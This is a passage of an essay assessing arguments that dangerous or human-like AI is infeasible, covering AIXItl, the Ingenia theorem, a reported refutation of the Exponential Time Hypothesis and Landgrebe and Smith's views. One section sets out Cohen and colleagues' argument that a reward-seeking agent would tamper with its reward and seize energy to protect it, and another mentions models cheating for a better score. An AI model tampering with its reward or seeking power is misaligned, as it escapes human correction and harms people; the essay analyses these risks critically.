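So a single cycle of AIXItl, even with one step per program, would take more computation than the universe has ever been able to do. It would find only the best agent that fits into 50 bytes, about the length of a short sentence. For programs of one megabyte, 2^l is roughly 10 to the power of 2.4 million.

Better hardware would barely increase the length of the programs AIXItl could search. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Ten years of that growth would allow programs only 33 bits (about four bytes) longer, even if AIXItl could use all the added compute. In Lloyd's model, the number of operations grows with the square of the universe's age, so waiting until the universe is ten times as old would add fewer than seven bits. A quantum computer could do better, because Grover's search algorithm needs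 only about the square root of the number of trials, but that would only raise the limit from 50 bytes to 100. Real chips also fall far short of Lloyd's limit.

AIXItl is an ordinary Turing machine, so with large enough limits on time and program length it could meet Fox's definition of a possible superintelligence, but it is extremely far from feasible.

### Why such an agent would be dangerous

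AIXI's formula lets people work out what a perfect reward-seeker would do. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that such an agent would tamper with its own reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* illustrates the argument with an agent that gets a reward when its camera detects a human smile.

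Everything such an agent has seen is consistent with either the smile or the camera's reading bringing the reward. The agent can test this by gluing a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera. If the reward still arrives, the first explanation is ruled out, and the photograph is a more reliable source of reward than any real person. Cohen and colleagues make the point more generally. People send a reward to indicate that something in the world pleases them, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can refute that.

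In 2012 Hutter thought that AIXI probably wouldn't hack its reward, and he compared doing so to taking drugs, which lowers long-term reward because it leads to death. The 2022 argument is that an agent that tampers with its reward can still plan well, unlike an addict impaired by heroin. Just staring at the photograph would be harmless, but the agent's best plan is to make sure that nobody ever removes it. More energy always gives slightly better protection, even against a comet, so the agent would end up competing with people for the energy they need to grow food.

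Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* sets out six assumptions behind this conclusion and discusses designs and situations in which some of them would fail.

| The argument assumes that the agent… | This could fail if… |
| --- | --- |
| forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including where reward comes from, at least as well as a person | it isn't trying to get reward |
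| weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | its designers make it pessimistic, or training keeps it close to human behaviour |
| has no strong bias against the idea that reward is just the physical signal | it has only ever seen chessboards |
| can test that idea cheaply | it plans only for the near future, so even a short experiment costs a lot |
| can probably achieve anything that theory doesn't rule out, given enough possible actions | it works in a sealed room with its operator |
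| would probably beat weaker opponents whenever winning is possible | it isn't capable enough |

The first assumption is the most contested. AIXI pursues reward because reward is in its formula. In training, by contrast, rewards adjust a neural network, which may end up pursuing something else. Similarly, a person can know that heroin would feel wonderful and still not want any. Cohen replies that people have innate drives as well as the ones they learn from reward. He adds that an agent can't do well at unfamiliar video games unless it works out what brings reward and pursues it.

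I think this reply shows only that a very capable agent must be able to pursue reward, not that it must put reward above everything else. The argument is therefore strongest for AIXI, which cannot exist, and weaker for the systems that people can train. Some of those systems do cheat for a better score, as OpenAI's models did when they hacked into Hugging Face, but cheating doesn't show that they care only about the score.

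Cohen applies the argument only to AI that could take over the world if it tried. He doesn't expect human-level AI to be an existential risk except by helping to create something more advanced. He gives at most a 3% chance that fewer than ten groups will ever run such dangerously advanced agents carelessly where the law allows it. That 3% includes the chance that progress stalls and such AI never arrives. He supports the figure briefly, by noting that the world has billions of people and an enormous economy.

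### Approximations that do run

In theory, a player could achieve perfect chess by searching every possible line to the end of the game, but the search is far too long for any computer anyone has built. Hutter (2012) says in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that machines can get closer and closer to perfect chess without reaching it, and that the same is true of AIXI. IBM's Deep Blue was nowhere near perfect in 1997, but it played well enough to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

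The best-known early approximation of AIXI is a program that Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published in 2011. It replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors from data compression, and the exhaustive search through possible futures with a Monte Carlo method, which samples some of them at random. Hutter reports that the same agent learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. He wrote that it would be "sensational" if one algorithm could learn hundreds of arcade games this way. By 2015 DeepMind's deep Q-network, a neural network rather than a scaled-down AIXI, had learned to play 49 Atari games.

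Researchers are still looking for ways to avoid the exhaustive search. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) discusses Self-AIXI, which keeps a collection of strategies and reweights them by how well each predicts the agent's own actions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that directly predicts its total reward over a fixed number of steps without modelling its surroundings. It rounds that total down to one of M levels between 0 and 1, so with 100 levels the rounding error stays below 0.01. Neither design rivals today's commercial models.

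Those models are neural networks, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a significant gap between AIXI theory and current practice. They also list some of AI's achievements by 2026, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A large language model takes up many gigabytes, so trying every program of that size would be hopeless. Developers can still find good models because training improves a single model step by step, which avoids the factor of 2^l that comes from searching blindly.

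AIXI therefore sets an upper limit on intelligence, but the theory does not show that this limit is too low for an agent to be dangerous. Like Chalmers, Hutter doubts that humans are close to the top of the intelligence scale. He adds that even near the top, a tiny advantage might decide which agent survives or holds power, much as a split second decides a race. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. Such a system could still be far less intelligent than AIXI.

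A sceptic who argues from AIXI that nobody will encounter a dangerous system would have to show that every practical method, not just exhaustive search, is too slow. The Ingenia theorem is an attempt to prove something like this for human-like AI that learns from data.

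## The Ingenia theorem: is human-like AI too hard to learn from data?

The Ingenia theorem is a mathematical result about how long it takes to learn a pattern from examples. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five co-authors presented it in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) as a proof that nobody can build human-like AI through machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, so they don't deny that a thinking machine is possible in principle. But they argue that building one is not feasible, and that it is astronomically unlikely that anyone will build something like a human mind in the next few decades.

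The argument depends on how quickly running time grows with the size of a problem. Aaronson (2011) had already argued in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that running time matters to philosophy, including the debate about whether machines can think.

### Easy problems, hard problems and worst cases

Suppose you are planning a party and the guest list must meet a set of conditions, each naming up to three people. One condition might be that Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carla stays away. Computer scientists call the problem of meeting all the conditions 3-SAT. Ten people give 2^10 = 1,024 possible guest lists, which a computer can check in an instant. A hundred people give about 1.3 × 10^30, and a computer that checked a billion lists a second would need 40 trillion years to check them all.

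Checking every possible guest list takes exponential time, because each extra person doubles the work. A method takes polynomial time if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. A method that took n³ steps would handle a hundred people in a million steps. Checking a single proposed guest list takes only polynomial time, since you go through the conditions once.

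P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give you one for every problem in NP, and 3-SAT is NP-hard. Nobody knows whether P and NP are the same class. Most researchers suspect they differ, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), but some problems that looked hard have turned out to be easy. In 2002, three computer scientists in Kanpur found a polynomial-time test for whether a number is prime (MIT Technology Review, *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science*, 2021).

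NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method solves every list of conditions, but many lists are still easy. If no condition requires anyone to stay away, you can invite everybody. If each condition involves only two people, then "Ann or Bob comes" means that Bob must come if Ann doesn't, and a computer can follow chains of these implications to an answer in polynomial time. A single party can't be NP-hard, because a program that prints the right guest list is fast, though somebody still has to find that program.

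### The task that the theorem describes

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI. Ingenia can collect examples of situations paired with something a person might do in them, and has to find a program of at most K bits that behaves similarly. They call this problem AI-by-Learning. The program A succeeds if

Pr[A(s) is in B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε

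where s is a randomly drawn situation, B(s) is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the score that random guessing would get. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show ten of them, guessing is right 1% of the time.

Ingenia only has to beat guessing by a small margin, ε, and doesn't have to succeed every time. Both the margin and the chance of success may shrink as n, the number of bits needed to describe a situation, grows, but no faster than 1 over a fixed power of n. A margin of 1/n² is therefore acceptable, but 1/2^n shrinks too fast.

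Ingenia has other advantages over real engineers. The examples contain no errors, a suitable program definitely exists, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even with these advantages, the real task must be at least as hard.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. You get examples, each a string of n bits paired with an answer of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most k bits gets every answer right, or no program of that size beats a coin toss by more than a tiny margin, such as 1/2^√n (about 10^−30 when n is 10,000). The task is to work out which is true.

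This sounds easy, but a short hidden rule can produce answers that look random, much as a cipher does to anyone without the key. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning, which we can call M, would solve it:

1. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were situations and human behaviour.
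2. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples and count its correct answers.
3. Repeat this many times, because M may succeed only occasionally, and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

Suppose M succeeds once in a hundred runs and its successful programs are right 51% of the time. After 500 runs, the chance that all have failed is below 1%. Out of a million answers, a successful program would get about 510,000 right and a useless one about 500,000, give or take 500, so the two are easy to tell apart. The procedure takes polynomial time if M does.

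A fast M would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. The theorem concludes that there is no such M, on the assumption that P and NP differ. (Strictly, it assumes slightly more, namely that methods using random choices can't solve every NP problem quickly either.)

### Decoys

Many of the AI systems that engineers release seem very human-like. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the engineers must have used a fast procedure or cut a slow one short, and that neither can solve AI-by-Learning. They consider the resulting systems at best "decoys", which look like minds but behave differently from people in exponentially many situations. They add that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make the pieces and fit them together would also be a fast way to make the whole.

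They expect careful tests to expose any decoy, and they say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. This makes their claim hard to refute, because they can attribute any success to a weak test. But they also say that existing systems fail even Ingenia's very low standard, and we can check this against ordinary writing. Suppose the situation is a piece of text and the behaviour is the next word. If 500 of 50,000 words would be natural, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and any modern chatbot does far better. They could reply that the theorem is about situations of ever-increasing length, but people only deal with situations of limited length too.

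In 2026 van Rooij and Guest used the theorem to warn psychologists against treating AI systems as minds or as substitutes for human participants in experiments. They expect the Sun to die before anyone creates human-level general AI through machine learning. Radboud University also reports that they compare AI systems to tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before anyone could explain the tides. A system that predicts what people do may likewise explain nothing about how they think, so the warning to psychologists is a good one whether or not the theorem is correct.

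### Guerzhoy's objections

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the theorem is not about human behaviour. The first step of the proof gives the learning method M examples that may have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour well and fail on these examples without contradiction. The proof works only if M can learn from any source whose examples a computer can generate in polynomial time. It therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, which researchers have essentially known since the 1980s.

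Guerzhoy compares this to calling one particular SAT problem intractable because SAT in general is NP-hard. That particular problem might be easy, like planning a party where each condition names only two people. Human behaviour is also highly structured. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people rarely write gibberish.

Guerzhoy illustrates the flaw with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If you replace "human-like AI" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", every step of the proof still holds, yet a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. His other example is telling dark pictures from bright ones. The same proof would make this intractable to learn, although it is easy for pictures of any size, so the example works even if a defender objects that photographs of a fixed size are too simple for the theorem to apply.

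A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues give a formula for success, but it refers to a set of human behaviours that they never specify, so nothing in the mathematics distinguishes people from any other source of examples.

A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. No method is best for every possible pattern, but a method can suit a particular kind of data very well. Convolutional neural networks look for the same small features all over an image, which suits photographs, where an edge or an eye can appear anywhere. People may never find the right preferences for learning human-level intelligence, but no mathematical proof rules out finding them. Neerlandistiek's (2024) account of a talk by van Rooij describes the problem as NP-hard "without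 additional assumptions on the class of models", and an inductive bias is such an assumption.

Guerzhoy also considers a narrower version of the claim, that people can carry out complicated procedures, such as encrypting a message, which a learner may never work out from the output alone. But people usually do such things with pen and paper, and learning gets easier if the training data include the intermediate steps. It may be very easy if the data include the computer code for the procedure. Hiding the steps makes learning hard, but a result that depends on hiding them is weak evidence about whether a machine could learn to think.

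The original paper and comments by van Rooij come closest to a reply. According to Guerzhoy, both imply that the proof's restriction to sources a computer can sample in polynomial time is important. He answers that this restriction still allows a great deal that no person would ever do.

The objection seems decisive against the claim to have proved human-like AI intractable. Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved the opposite, and he agrees that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable. But van Rooij and colleagues need much more than the absence of such a proof. The lack of a guaranteed method doesn't make success astronomically unlikely, just as the lack of one for 3-SAT doesn't stop people from solving most of the 3-SAT problems they meet.

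### What evolution and children suggest

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts sceptical arguments by what they say about human-level language:

- No computer can produce it.
- A computer could produce it, but only in an infeasible amount of time.
- A model could produce it, but can't learn to from a feasible amount of data.
- Language models lack the capacity to represent it.
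- It isn't a computation at all.

The Ingenia theorem is a claim about learning, and Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many other arguments reduce to the same claim. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller predicted that no model trained only on text could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". OpenAI's GPT-3 managed simple sums that same year. The prediction failed because they had underestimated what a model could learn from text.

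Guerzhoy also asks how humans could exist if making them were intractable, since evolution is a physical process and it produced creatures that talk. He argues that either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, and he would sooner doubt that P and NP differ. But his earlier objection allows a simpler explanation, that producing human-level minds could be an easy case of a problem that is hard in general. In that case, their existence would not be evidence about whether P equals NP.

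An unlikely event also remains possible because of the selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom pointed out. Children are better evidence, since billions of them have learned to talk within a few years, and the selection effect can't explain that. They show that learning human behaviour is tractable for a learner with the right starting point. But a child starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, so children don't show how hard it is for an engineer to find another starting point that works.

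### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Van Rooij and colleagues say that any attempt to learn behaviour of realistic complexity will take an "astronomical" amount of time and data. NP-hardness alone does not imply this. It rules out polynomial time if P and NP differ, but some slower methods could still be practical. For example, a method that took n^(log log n) steps would need about nine billion steps when n is 1,000 (using base-2 logarithms), which a laptop could do in seconds.

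To get from "NP-hard" to an estimate of the time needed, researchers usually assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It says that there is some fixed number c above 1 such that no method can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in fewer than about c^n steps. (The variables are the people in the party example.)

In October 2026 AI systems proved the hypothesis false. OpenAI announced its refutation on October 26, and Anthropic published its own hours later. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that an OpenAI model had found the proof on October 16 and that the company had checked it the next day with Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that an internal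 Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input, also on October 16.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

where the O allows for a constant factor in the exponent. As n grows, the exponent gets smaller relative to n, so the running time eventually drops below c^n for every c above 1. That is enough to refute ETH, but the time still grows faster than any polynomial, so the question of P and NP remains open.

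The saving is far too small to use. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of this family could beat the older methods on general 3-SAT only for problems with more than about 2^6000 variables. That number has about 1,800 digits, while the number of atoms in the visible universe has about 80. In an AFP interview published in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said that almost nobody outside the field would notice any immediate consequences.

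Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extends the saving to any computation that works by guessing an answer and checking it, but the saving is so small that it doesn't carry over to some problems. It does carry over to finding the smallest group of people in a network such that every friendship includes someone from the group. If the group's members must also be linked to one another through friendships within it, *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) reports no known speed-up of this kind. The natural translation of that requirement into 3-SAT uses about n log n variables for a network of n people, and the extra variables cancel the gain.

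Brunner and colleagues propose going back to an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. The three assumptions now stand as follows:

| Assumption | Running times it rules out for 3-SAT | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P and NP differ | Any polynomial, such as n³ | Open |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | 2^(n^0.99), or the same with any other fixed power below 1 | Open |
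| Exponential Time Hypothesis | c^n for values of c too close to 1 | False |

The Ingenia theorem does not assume ETH, so its formal statement still stands. The practical conclusion was weak even before October. Brunner and colleagues show that if translating a 3-SAT problem of size s into some other problem gives one of size s^b, the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out solving that other problem much faster than 2^(n^(1/b)), where n is its size. If b were 10 for AI-by-Learning, a value chosen only for illustration, the bound for a problem of size one million would be 2^(1,000,000^0.1), or about 16 steps. ETH would have given practically the same figure. Van Rooij and colleagues would need a much more detailed calculation to show that the number of steps is astronomical at the sizes engineers deal with.

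The refutation also affects how far we should trust such assumptions. Many researchers had relied on ETH for more than 25 years, although Ryan Williams of MIT had long doubted it in public. Sceptics whose case rests on nobody having found a faster method now have to allow for AI systems that look for one.

### Hard problems and dangerous machines

Walsh makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on how the machine is built. He writes that even exponential growth in computing power is not enough to solve some problems. If you plan the party by checking every possible guest list, a computer a million times faster lets you add only about 20 people. Walsh concedes that much of this concerns the worst case, and that AI often gets by with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually give a good answer. But there are limits to how good heuristics can be, and he expects that for some kinds of problem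 even a superhuman machine couldn't find a good approximate answer.

He is probably right, but the people such a machine might harm can't solve those problems either. If two companies plan delivery routes through a thousand towns, the one with the better routes wins, even if neither finds the shortest. Yampolskiy's reply about undecidable problems applies here too. Hard problems would keep a machine below the danger threshold only if they held it back much more than they held back its opponents.

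The Ingenia theorem has a similar gap. By its definition, a program succeeds only when it does something that a person might do, so a chess program that beat the world champion with moves no human would consider would fail. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human-like or -level" systems as though the two went together, but a superintelligence could be very unlike a person. It also needn't learn only from human behaviour. A system can learn mathematics by trial and error, using a proof checker to verify its proofs.

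Computational hardness does protect people in at least one area, encryption. Banks and governments use codes that are easy to apply and, as far as anyone has publicly shown, infeasible to break without the key. NP-hardness wouldn't be enough, because a code must be hard to break for nearly every key, not just in the worst case. According to Tamindir, OpenAI told Williams it was reasonably sure that its refutation of ETH broke no encryption, though in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos had developed an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Even if a cipher were unbreakable, a machine could steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over.

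## Landgrebe and Smith: can the mind be modelled at all?

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go further than van Rooij and colleagues. They think that even unlimited time to learn would not be enough, because nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a mind. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is impossible for mathematical reasons. They defended that conclusion against newer objections in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026).

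Landgrebe and Smith argue that no program will ever reproduce human intelligence. They reason that computers run algorithms, and algorithms carry out mathematical models. Human intelligence, however, comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings, and mathematics can model complex systems only partly and for limited purposes.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, contrasting complex systems with logic systems. Equations can capture the behaviour of a logic system, however many parts it has. A nuclear reactor is a logic system as long as it stays under control. A complex system takes in energy from outside, gains and loses parts, and changes how its parts affect one another, so equations that once fitted it may stop fitting.

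### Ergodicity and the losing gamble

The argument's central mathematical claim is that complex systems are not ergodic. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Throwing dice is ergodic because the average is about 3.5 whether one person throws a die a million times or a million people throw a die once each.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin toss multiplies your wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, so the typical player loses about 5% a round.

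Suppose everyone starts with £100 and plays 100 rounds. The average over all possible outcomes is about £13,000, but the typical player has 52p left. Only about 14% of players end up ahead, and a very few of them win so much that they raise the average.

This matters for machine learning because training makes a model's average error small on a set of past examples. The error is likely to stay small on future cases only if they come from the same distribution, with the same kinds of case turning up about as often. A program trained on airline bookings up to 2019 would have been badly wrong about April 2020. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life is always changing in this way, so nobody can collect an adequate sample of it.

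But a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to learn. If someone tosses a coin once and then writes down the result repeatedly, the sequence is all heads or all tails. Its share of heads never matches the 50% average across many such sequences, so the process is not ergodic, but once you have seen the first entry you can predict all the others. The gamble is easy to learn too. Anyone who watches a few hundred rounds can work out the rule and use it to make money. Your wealth typically grows by about 0.6% a round if you stake only a quarter of it each time.

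They admit that the gamble is much simpler than any real complex system. The real difficulty is that the rules keep changing, which is a separate problem from ergodicity. When the rules change, a trained model is no longer guaranteed to keep working, but that doesn't show that it will fail, and people have no such guarantee either.

Landgrebe and Smith believe that the human brain can respond suitably to such processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. The philosopher Jonathan Simon doubts that people are so good at it. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), he points out that nobody can tell whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so people pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. A computer can follow that kind of rule of thumb without modelling the atmosphere.

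### Computable, if anyone knew the model

Defenders of neural networks often cite the universal approximation theorem. Under this theorem, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like, provided the inputs stay within fixed bounds. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what people perceive to what they do, some network must approximate it closely.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem doesn't show whether training would ever find that network. They add that real situations don't stay within fixed bounds, and that there may be no stable function to approximate, since what people do depends on their past. They are right about training, but their point about the past is weaker, because the past can be part of the input, as the earlier part of a conversation is for a chatbot.

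A deeper objection draws on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer (a quantum one, if necessary) can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A brain is such a system, so a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is only a conjecture, and that using it would also require the right equations and the exact starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with everything around the brain that affects it. Even then, the simulation would show only one course that one brain might take.

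Landgrebe and Smith concede a lot in this reply, writing that they do not claim a complex system's behaviour is "uncomputable once known". They are also strict materialists about intelligence. So they leave open that a program with human-level intelligence exists, in Fox's sense that some Turing machine would have it, and deny only that anyone can find it. They call this a mathematical impossibility, but their claim is about what is feasible. Evolution, however, produced intelligence without any equations.

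The figure of 10^26 particles also applies only if the goal is to copy a particular brain. Simon compares this to predicting a particular hurricane. Forecasters can't say far in advance which houses it will hit, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves like a real one. Similarly, copying a particular person may be hopeless, but producing some human-level mind is not. He also imagines a 1980s sceptic who denies that drum machines make music because they can't perfectly copy a human drummer.

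### Rapaport's two meanings of "cannot"

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, distinguishes an "Epistemic Cannot" from a "Logical Cannot" in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). The epistemic version is that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, and the logical version is that no such method can exist. Turing's result that no general method can identify every program that never finishes is of the logical kind, because such a method would lead to a contradiction.

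Landgrebe and Smith say they mean logical impossibility, but they offer no proof like Turing's. Their evidence is a long survey of existing methods and their shortcomings. They accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but say this problem would take a revolution greater than the invention of calculus. "We are not holding our breath," Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022). They also say that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, and that the opinion of two great physicists is not a proof. He compares the argument to saying that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough.

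He also thinks that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. Human drivers have accidents, so a self-driving car only needs to have fewer serious ones. They have since denied asking for a perfect copy. They say that nobody can model, at any level of exactness, how even a foraging parrot deals with a situation it has never met.

That correction is fair, but it still describes only what nobody can do yet. It is also hard to reconcile with their own view that machines can partly emulate the mind. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare such an emulation to a weather forecast, which only partly reproduces the weather. Yet weather forecasts are useful and have improved over the decades. The practical question is how good a partial model has to be before it is dangerous.

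### Does a dangerous machine need a human mind?

As Rapaport reconstructs the argument, one premise is that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. Against this, he quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977 that we still don't understand feathers, but we can fly.

An early version of the argument shows how much depends on this premise. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that AGI is impossible because it would have to reproduce human dialogue, which cannot be modelled mathematically. Six years later, even Floridi said he could no longer tell a chat system's writing from a person's. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that conversation involves much more than text. Their book gives the example of knowing how long to pause, which differs between a memorial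 dinner and a cocktail party. But a machine wouldn't need that skill to break into a bank.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the program AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but they don't call it intelligent because it can't deal with new kinds of problem. By the same standard, a system could beat people at research, hacking and military planning without counting as intelligent, and it could still harm them. Simon similarly argues that humans did not come to dominate chimpanzees by being better at thinking like a chimpanzee.

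Landgrebe and Smith also argue that machines will never seek power because they will never have a will, which they say can't be modelled mathematically either. But a chess program plays effectively towards checkmate whether or not it wants anything. A human with bad intentions could also supply the will that a machine lacked.

The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland accepts that AGI is impossible but rejects the claim in the book's title. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world* (2024), he worries that people lose skills when they rely on machines, which is a real danger but doesn't require superintelligence. In 1995, for example, the crew of the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty satellite navigation system for some thirty hours and ran onto a sandbank.

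### Benchmarks and new proofs

People often cite rising scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI systems, as evidence that AGI is on its way. Landgrebe and Smith give good reasons to distrust these scores. One is contamination, where the questions or answers get into a model's training data. They cite OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, which found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses code that isn't public, leading models at first scored about 23%, compared with more than 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that the newer problems are also harder.

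The audit also looked at 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found flaws in 59.4% of them. But some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes a model's score too low.

Landgrebe and Smith say that bad benchmarks weaken the case that machines have general intelligence, but don't show that machines lack it. They still expect machines to fail fresh tests that nobody has trained for, because machines can't cope with sequences of text that are absent from their training data.

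An unsolved mathematical problem is an almost ideal test of this. If nobody has found the solution, it can't have leaked into the training data. If the proof is written in Lean, a computer checks every step, so fluent writing earns no credit. And although a company can test many models and publish only the best score, doing so can't make a wrong proof correct.

Landgrebe and Smith's paper, dated October 9, doesn't mention recent OpenAI results that had already cast doubt on the prediction. In September an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.) On October 6 OpenAI released results on 372 more open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that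 OpenAI counts 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. According to thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, most took a single prompt, and the average solution took about three hours' worth of computing.

Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, single cases that show a general claim to be false and the easy kind of result a computer might find just by searching. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, have solved dozens of open problems within a few months. They include the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem, which was solved on November 20.

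A defender could say, with some justification, that the proofs only recombine ideas from the training data. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found a favourite trick of his, from ergodic theory, in two of OpenAI's solutions. But the two problems were almost unrelated, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". He also remarked that human mathematicians apply the same few tricks again and again. If applying an old trick to a new problem doesn't count as coping with novelty, most human mathematics doesn't count either.

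The Navier–Stokes equations describe fluid flow, and turbulence is one of the book's main examples of a system that nobody can model adequately. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds, which no real fluid has, so it exposes a flaw in a famous model without making turbulence predictable. This suits Landgrebe and Smith's argument quite well, except that a machine found the proof.

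None of the new proofs provides a model of the mind, but they make it less safe to assume that the necessary mathematics will never be found, since humans are no longer the only ones looking for it.

### Tasks that a machine can check

OpenAI's model made no progress on most of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried, and according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company has not released data about which ones those were. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results so far, though he expects people who understand the new ideas to find some. Skill at proofs may also be a poor guide to a model's other abilities. A person who solved a famous problem would probably be good at many other things, but developers can train a model specifically on mathematics.

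Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if there is a quick, reliable way to check an answer, as with a proof or a game of chess. Running a company or negotiating a peace treaty is open-ended. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes a similar difference within science. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity, and in physics, experiments ultimately decide whether a theory is right.

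This gap is partly what Landgrebe and Smith would expect. A model can fail at a proof 9,999 times, succeed on the next attempt, and lose only computing time. A government negotiates a particular treaty once, with people who change their behaviour in response. Like the player in Peters's gamble, it has to live with one outcome and can't average over all the ways things might have gone. Past data are least reliable in situations like this.

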